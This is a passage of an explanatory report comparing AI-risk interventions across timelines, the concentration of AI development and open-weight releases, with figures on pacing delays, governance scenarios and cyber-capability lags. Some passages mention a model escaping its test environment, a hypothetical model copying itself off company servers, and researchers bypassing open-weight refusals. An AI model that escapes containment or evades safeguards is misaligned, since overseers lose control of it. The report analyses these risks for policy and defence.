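- No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, does lasting damage.
- Enough people with good enough values have power.
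- Those people don't settle on the wrong values too early, and can strike bargains with people who want something else.

Two people, called Mia and Will in the note, each estimated a probability for each of the four conditions. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying each person's four probabilities gives their estimate of the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1.

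| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
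| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The first row of Mia's table helps explain why 2035 comes out best. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If China does gain one, she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. For the United States, the chance of a decisive lead falls from 85% to 55% and then 35%, and the chance of a coup given that lead falls from 22% to 10% and then 7%. The total risk in 2027 is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. In 2035 it is about 20%, because the American risk falls by more than the Chinese risk rises. In 2045 most of the risk comes from China, and the total is about 27%, slightly more than the 25% that her table implies.

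By the note's figures, the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 timeline on Mia's estimates, and 54% more on Will's. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. With unrounded products, the two percentages are 31% and 56%.

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, a difference too large to come from rounding. She therefore values the 2035 future about 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one, not the 1.93 times given in the note. This means work aimed at 2045 has to reduce takeover risk by about 75% more than work aimed at 2035, rather than 93% more. The order of the three timelines doesn't change.

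Forethought's researchers warn that they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Before doing the calculation, they thought the future would probably be best on long timelines, because short ones seemed chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes over time. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that work against takeover is worth more when the future it saves is better.

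Their caution is justified, because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two probabilities. If those were the same on both timelines, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 one by Mia's estimates and 6% more by Will's. Mia describes her numbers for both as "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. The gap would also shrink if a merely decent future were worth nearly as much as the best one, since the last two conditions would then matter much less.

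A planner also has to account for the probability of each timeline, which Forethought left out. If the 2027 timeline is twice as likely as the 2035 one, work aimed at 2027 does more good in expectation on either person's numbers, even when it reduces takeover risk by only four fifths as much as work aimed at 2035. A two-to-one ratio is no longer far-fetched, since Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace AI researchers next year.

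### Whether to favour short timelines or long ones

One argument for favouring short timelines is that fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each additional person makes more difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this by assuming that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. Under that assumption, if one problem will receive ten times as much work as another, an extra year of work on it is worth a tenth as much.

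Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using the median guesses of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that work on it would be 1.5 times as well targeted because near events are easier to foresee, and that safety work for later AI would eventually receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI.

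The result changed when Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow. In his second model, effort on both problems keeps growing exponentially, and what matters is how much work people have already done on each. The median guess was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which made work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models.

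His "early" period ends in 2035, and AI arriving by then no longer looks unlikely. Ord, who recommends planning for a broad range of dates, has a median estimate of 2038, which makes the two periods roughly equally likely. Replacing 0.22 with 1 and keeping the other guesses gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both now favour early AI. But this result doesn't help in choosing whether to prepare for 2027 or 2034. The other guesses are also more than ten years old and were never precise. Estimates of how much more work later AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

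Which areas are neglected also changes as researchers move into them. If most safety researchers now prepare for 2027, work that would help in 2040 may become more neglected than work aimed at 2027.

Another argument for focusing on short timelines is that takeover risk is probably higher on them, so there is more risk to reduce. This argument applies only to people who can reduce it. If a company is going to automate AI research within a year, an engineer there may be able to change how it monitors its models, but a first-year student probably can't. The student will have far more influence in ten years, after gaining skills and a senior job, while the engineer may have less than now. As Forethought notes, people in AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies and would probably lose influence if a government or a Chinese company took the lead.

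It is also easier to switch from preparing for short timelines to preparing for long ones than the other way round. Someone who prepares for 2027 has time to change plans if advanced AI doesn't arrive by then, and the research community they helped build can move on to other problems. Someone who prepares for 2040 may have no time left if it arrives earlier. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) found a similar asymmetry for a funder, who gains 40% from correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines but only 20% from correcting one in short timelines.

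This argument applies to money and most short projects, but not to work that has to happen in order. An eight-year training programme, for example, has to start early even if timelines turn out to be long.

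## Interventions that depend on how concentrated AI development is

When a few companies lead AI development, some interventions become easier because there are fewer companies to deal with, and others become more necessary because each company holds more power. It also matters which countries the companies are in, because an American law can bind three American developers but not a Chinese one.

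### Safety work inside one company

Suppose a safety team can halve the risk from its own company's models, and every leading company's models are equally risky. If there is only one leading company, the team halves the total risk. With three companies it cuts the total by a sixth, and with thirty by a sixtieth. The team reduces the total risk more if other companies adopt its methods. With three companies, if each of the other two has a 50% chance of adopting the methods, the expected cut rises from a sixth to a third.

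Anthropic's strategy relies on this kind of copying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt one another's published safety methods and compete for staff by behaving responsibly. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

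The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting. The effect also depends on companies competing for the same people, so it is probably stronger among three American companies than between American and Chinese ones. Amodei says the leading company can do the most to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. If he is right, copying them would not be enough.

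### When several companies have to respond together

The leading developers have published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds these policies strong where one company controls the decision. For example, if Anthropic's tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon, Anthropic can withhold the model without asking anyone else.

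Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. The laboratories, the cloud providers, the government and the developers of similar models would all have to act. Or suppose a model copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself, and nobody knows how serious the escape is. Mengesha found no explicit triggers or procedures for such cases in current policies, so the people in charge would start discussing what to do only after the emergency had begun, or would act without knowing what the others planned.

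Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little for emergencies because the company that prepares bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. For example, suppose an emergency team costs $10 million and produces $24 million in benefits, divided equally among the leading companies. A single company would pay for the team because it would receive the full $24 million. If there were two companies, either would still pay, since each would receive $12 million. With three companies, each would receive only $8 million, so none would pay for the team alone, although together they would be $14 million better off with it. In practice, much of the benefit goes to the public, so even a single company would probably prepare too little.

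Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players contributed money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the danger threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers don't know where their threshold lies either, although they can talk to one another for longer than players in a laboratory game.

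Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish emergency scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act when they had promised to.

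A registry saves more effort as the number of companies grows. Three companies can compare plans in three private conversations, but thirty would need 435, or thirty filings with a registry. Getting all thirty to file would be harder than getting three to. Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country or between two allies. The proposal is tentative, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

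### A unilateral delay

The closer a company's rivals are, the less time it can gain for the world by waiting. Suppose the leader is g ahead of its nearest rival and waits for a time d, and that no rival responds. Without the delay, the leader builds the first critical system on day T and the rival builds one on day T + g. With the delay, the leader finishes on day T + d. The first system arrives on the earlier of T + d and T + g, so:

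postponement of the first arrival = the smaller of g and d

If the leader is 90 days ahead of its rival and waits 42 days, the first system arrives 42 days later. If the leader is 14 days ahead, the same wait delays the first system by only 14 days, because the rival then builds it. With a 90-day lead, even a year's wait delays the first system by only 90 days.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his reasons, which were to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American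 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay could postpone the first critical system by the full 42 days if Anthropic's lead, g, is at least that long. The lead may be much shorter. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models shared first place on Epoch's index in October, and if their unreleased models are equally close, g is about zero and the delay would barely postpone the first critical system.

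But even with a long lead, 42 days would be too high, because the formula treats d as time lost and Anthropic's research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the later run should produce a better model and make up most of the lost time. Anthropic's lead would therefore limit the effect only if it were shorter than about three days.

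The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year however fast AI improves, and that AI's skill at choosing experiments rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin built a similar model in which the part of this skill that is hardest to check improved at a sixth of that rate, AI that outperforms top experts arrived in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This shows how much the model's dates depend on one uncertain number, but not how many days Anthropic's delay would gain.

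A delay can still be worthwhile if it barely changes when a capability first arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights, its next model will be harder to steal. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company would have given up little by delaying, so the delay would be weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

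#### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that, if the company did this throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is much larger than that of the pretraining delay because the wait applies to every new model.

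Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models came before the dangerous point, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

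#### If rivals respond

The formula also assumes that rivals keep their current pace, but they might slow down too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. If the two leading companies waited at the same time, the relevant gap would be their lead over the third.

If the leader slows down, rivals that copy it may slow down too, even if they don't want to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown leaves Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose China is nine months behind and every American company stops for a year. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, the first critical system would arrive nine months late. If they ran at only half speed without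 new American work to copy, closing the gap would take them 18 months, so the first system would arrive the full 12 months late.

A long unilateral stop could also make matters worse by giving the lead to a less careful company. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 60% if a rival does. Suppose the chance would be 95% if everyone stopped. Anthropic should then stop only if there is at least a 57% chance that the others will follow, since 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% is about 80%. But several companies may each believe they are the most careful, in which case they would all do the same calculation and none would stop.

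### Rules that bind every company

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that binds rivals reduces this pressure. It also increases g, because the gap is then measured to the nearest developer outside the rule. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table applies the formula to a complete one-year stop, taking "a few months" as three. The last row assumes that developers elsewhere are at least a year behind.

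| Who stops for a year | Nearest developer that doesn't stop | Gap | Most that the first arrival can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | 0–3 months | 0–3 months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | A company elsewhere | Over 12 months | 12 months |

Amodei's plan also widens from companies to governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that companies must slow down so that work to prevent risks can keep up. He wants companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a general pause because he thinks that AI has large benefits, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not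 build it first.

His November essay outlines an American law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block training or deployment when safety had not kept up with capabilities. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm.

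These rules would gain more time than Anthropic's voluntary measures, but perhaps not as much as Amodei wants. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock found that 60-day waits would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a different rule, letting each company use only 15% of its computing power to improve AI's capabilities, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

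Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, American rules alone can't be enough, and China has to be part of an agreement. Amodei seems to think that good choices inside the United States can achieve much more than Lifland does. They disagree largely about how hard alignment is, so knowing how many developers there are won't resolve the disagreement.

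#### Do the rules favour today's leaders?

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to secure their market position and block new competitors.

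Some of the rules would favour large companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $200 million would spend 10%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would be difficult for a newcomer without customers. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by exempting companies far from the frontier.

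Unlike the audits, the waiting period slows the leader most and lets followers catch up, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the audits. Amodei may benefit from parts of the law, but we can't tell from that whether the law would reduce the risk.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same conflict of interest. He thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and that voluntary monitoring is weak because it lacks the serious penalties that bank regulators, whom Amodei offers as a model, can impose. This is an argument for compulsory rules.

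### Competition policy

Competition policy tries to stop a few companies from dominating a market, so it is more useful when AI development is concentrated. But it can hinder a slowdown, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to train weaker models might count. Critics suspect that an exemption for such agreements would be abused, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the charge that AI companies want antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel. A law that limits the pace of development equally for every company avoids the problem, since the companies don't have to agree on anything.

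Breaking up a dominant company also makes it harder to delay AI development. If a company two years ahead of its rivals becomes two equal companies, each has less power, but the lead (g) falls from 24 months to zero and neither can gain time by waiting alone. A government that plans to spread AI development among more companies should therefore have binding rules ready first. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan that would do both, delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

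### Treaties and MIRI's four scenarios

A treaty's chance of success depends more on the number of states that must join than on the number of companies. If each state has an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all of them join is 64% for two states, 33% for five, and 11% for ten. In reality the decisions are linked, because a state that might refuse to join alone may agree once its main rival has joined.

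*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways that states could respond to advanced AI and rates four risks in each. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Light-Touch resembles today's world, with private companies and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to damage one another's projects.

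| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Moving AI development from several private companies to one national project lowers the rating for misuse from high to low, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models. It raises the ratings for war and for bad lock-in, in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The rating for loss of control stays high.

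The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and someone more optimistic about alignment would lower several of them. The ratings also assume that each scenario has already come about, so the low risk ratings for a halt don't account for the difficulty of achieving one. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback. A funder should multiply the benefit of a halt by the chance of achieving one before comparing treaty work with other interventions.

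Barnett and Scher recommend different research for each scenario:

- For Off Switch and Halt, how to win support from different countries, how to use control of specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium, which computing power to monitor, and how to respond to an AI emergency.
- For the US National Project, how to measure the American lead, how to bring other projects into the national one, what safety research to hand to AI systems once they can do it, and how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.
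- For Light-Touch, how to reduce racing between American companies, how much the government should see of private development, and how to protect model weights and secret algorithms.
- For Threat of Sabotage, how countries might sabotage one another's projects, whether that would lead to escalation, and how they could move to an agreement that they can verify.

They also recommend some work that helps across many scenarios, such as forecasting what models will be able to do and finding out whether controls on computing power are workable.

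Strong security inside AI companies can change from helpful to harmful depending on the scenario. Under Light-Touch, it is valuable because it stops thieves from taking the models. Threat of Sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each project. Emergency security that shut everyone out could upset the balance that was keeping development slow, so the intervention's score in that column might be negative.

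### Safeguards against a small group seizing power

If one company or government is far ahead in AI, nobody may be able to stop its leaders from taking power. The risk is lower if thirty companies have similar systems, because a group that takes control of one still faces the other twenty-nine. Forethought's estimates of this risk accounted for part of the difference between its timelines. Safeguards include requiring several people to approve how a company uses its strongest models, and training those models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally.

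Some measures proposed for safety would help here too. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice an executive using a powerful model in secret, but would also need someone outside the company who can act on the report. Other safety measures add to the danger. A government that can halt any company's training has power over the whole industry, and a corrupt one could use that power to favour its allies. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent such decisions from being arbitrary or secret. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn that rules based on subjective risk assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

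Suppose these safeguards are worth 10 if one developer becomes dominant and 1 if none does. With a 25% chance of dominance, their expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1, or 3.25. A funder who waited to see whether a developer became dominant would save money in the 75% of cases where none did. But if one did, the people who control it might be able to refuse the safeguards, and the funder could no longer get the value of 10.

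## Interventions that depend on open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, measures that rely on the company controlling the model no longer constrain anyone who downloads a copy. Measures that protect the potential targets of an attack still work, and often become more valuable.

### Which measures need control of the weights

| Measure | While only the developer has the weights | Once anyone can download them |
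|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer can spot a user planning an attack | It can't see what people do with their own copies |
| Misuse filters | They block dangerous requests | They cover only the developer's own service |
| Customer checks | Only vetted users get the riskiest functions | Anyone can avoid the check by downloading the model |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep running |
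| Restricted release | Chosen defenders get a head start | The head start is over |
| Compute thresholds | Legal duties apply before and after release | Mostly the duties before release still help |
| Safeguards built into the weights | They add to the filters | They work until someone alters the model |
| Patching software | It helps | It helps more, because there are more capable attackers |
| Biosecurity, detection, public preparedness | They help | They help more, for the same reason |

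SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026, after the US government ordered a suspension. Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the same way, because people can run it on their own machines without Z.ai knowing.

The interventions in the last two rows don't depend on who controls the model. If a hospital has fixed a flaw in its software, an attacker can't use that flaw, whichever model helped to find it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching networks for intruders, and practising how to run a ward without computers also help whoever controls the model. All these measures help against attackers who don't use AI, too.

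The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that developers can't recall open-weight models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace. The experts expect safeguards of every kind to fail sometimes, so they discuss resilience as a separate line of defence, including stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats.

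#### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold places legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Thresholds help somewhat with open models, because a regulator can use them to require tests before a company publishes the weights. But the regulator can't enforce the requirement against a developer outside its jurisdiction that has no reason to comply, or track what people do with the model after downloading it.

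Thresholds also miss improvements that need little new training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on well-defended software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A rule that counted only the computing power used for this further training might have treated GLM-5.3 as a minor update.

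### What a restriction on a closed model buys

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most attackers roughly until open-weight models catch up. Postponing attacks has some value in itself, but most of the benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Suppose defenders need six months to find and fix the flaws that the new model could exploit, and that they work at a steady pace. Then:

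share of the work finished in time = lag ÷ time needed, up to a maximum of 1

Defenders can finish two thirds of the work during a four-month lag and all of it during a twelve-month lag. Two more months would let them finish the job if the lag is four months, but wouldn't help with it if the lag is already twelve, though they could use the time for something else.

Defenders can get the same result by working faster. If extra staff cut the job from six months to three, even the four-month lag is long enough. Without the extra staff, a water company that gets access to the restricted model two months late has only two months left and finishes a third of the work.

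The formula gives an upper limit, because attackers may not have to wait for an open model. They could steal the weights, or find another company's closed model with weaker filters. The formula also assumes that doing two thirds of the work gives two thirds of the protection. That assumption is reasonable across many separate hospitals, but a single hospital that still has one serious flaw may be hardly safer than before.

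### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model publicly, but gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

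The company had a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, but *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, also found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The results were less encouraging for the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic had scanned, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

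| High or critical flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 flaws were reported unchecked at the maintainers' request. Anthropic gives several reasons why so few had been patched. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public, and much of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But it acknowledges that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. High or critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

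Companies patched their own code much faster because they didn't have to check a stranger's report, write to a volunteer and wait. Anthropic reports that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The restriction gave everyone the same number of months, but a software company with paid engineers could patch far more flaws in that time.

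The number of patches kept rising, but not by enough to clear the backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of every severity and maintainers had patched 97. By September, the security company VulnCheck found 421 patched on the same dashboard, but Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings to maintainers. Those 421 patches amounted to under 2% of the 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had already flagged by May.

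Some of those 23,019 will be false alarms or minor, but the open-source part of the work still needed more than a few months at that pace. A funder who wanted to make the restriction more valuable could have paid people to check reports and write fixes, because finding flaws was no longer the slow step.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The organisations that joined in June had also missed the first two months of the head start.

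### When open-weight models caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight candidate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came sooner. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It published the weights later that month, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

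Whether GLM-5.3 was comparable depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks by itself, and concluded that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in public hands. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below the 78.0% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, more than any earlier open model but fewer than the leading closed ones.

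Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a clearer case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), although neither model completed the hardest one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot published the weights in November, seven months after the restriction began. So Glasswing's head start lasted between five and seven months, depending on which open model counts as the match.

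The estimates of the hacking lag given earlier fall in a similar range. The table shows which models each test compared.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, older cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
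| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

For the first row, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 tasks, ranging from what a data analyst could do to what requires ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. On the main older cyber range, a model had to complete up to 32 steps against a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the full set of steps would take an expert 20 hours. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the tasks because it had only a few. None of the ranges had active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-run company.

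The lag has stayed roughly the same since July, but the models attackers can download have improved a great deal and also cost less to use. A long attempt on a range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### When a patch helps the attacker

Publishing a security fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have installed the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and asked it to attack that version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took no more than two days, but setting up the experiment cost over $100,000.

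Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about the same total spending. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates every week, which may be too slow if an attack takes two days to build. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. The time needed for defence should therefore include the time it takes users to get the update. Spending money on finding more flaws could do harm if the fixes are public for weeks before users get them.

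### Whether safeguards in open weights last

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over to the copies people download, but it offers little protection. AISI found that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied when AISI repeated the request. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against the Claude models they tested. Ament and colleagues met no refusals, though they had described the work as a security exercise.

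Removing dangerous material from the training data works better than adding safeguards after training, at least in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The result also may not carry over to the models that matter most, since GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models tested.

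Another approach, tamper resistance, trains a finished model so that the dangerous ability is hard to restore with further training. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the test could make the safeguards fail. Developers should therefore be cautious about publishing weights just because a safeguard passed their own tests.

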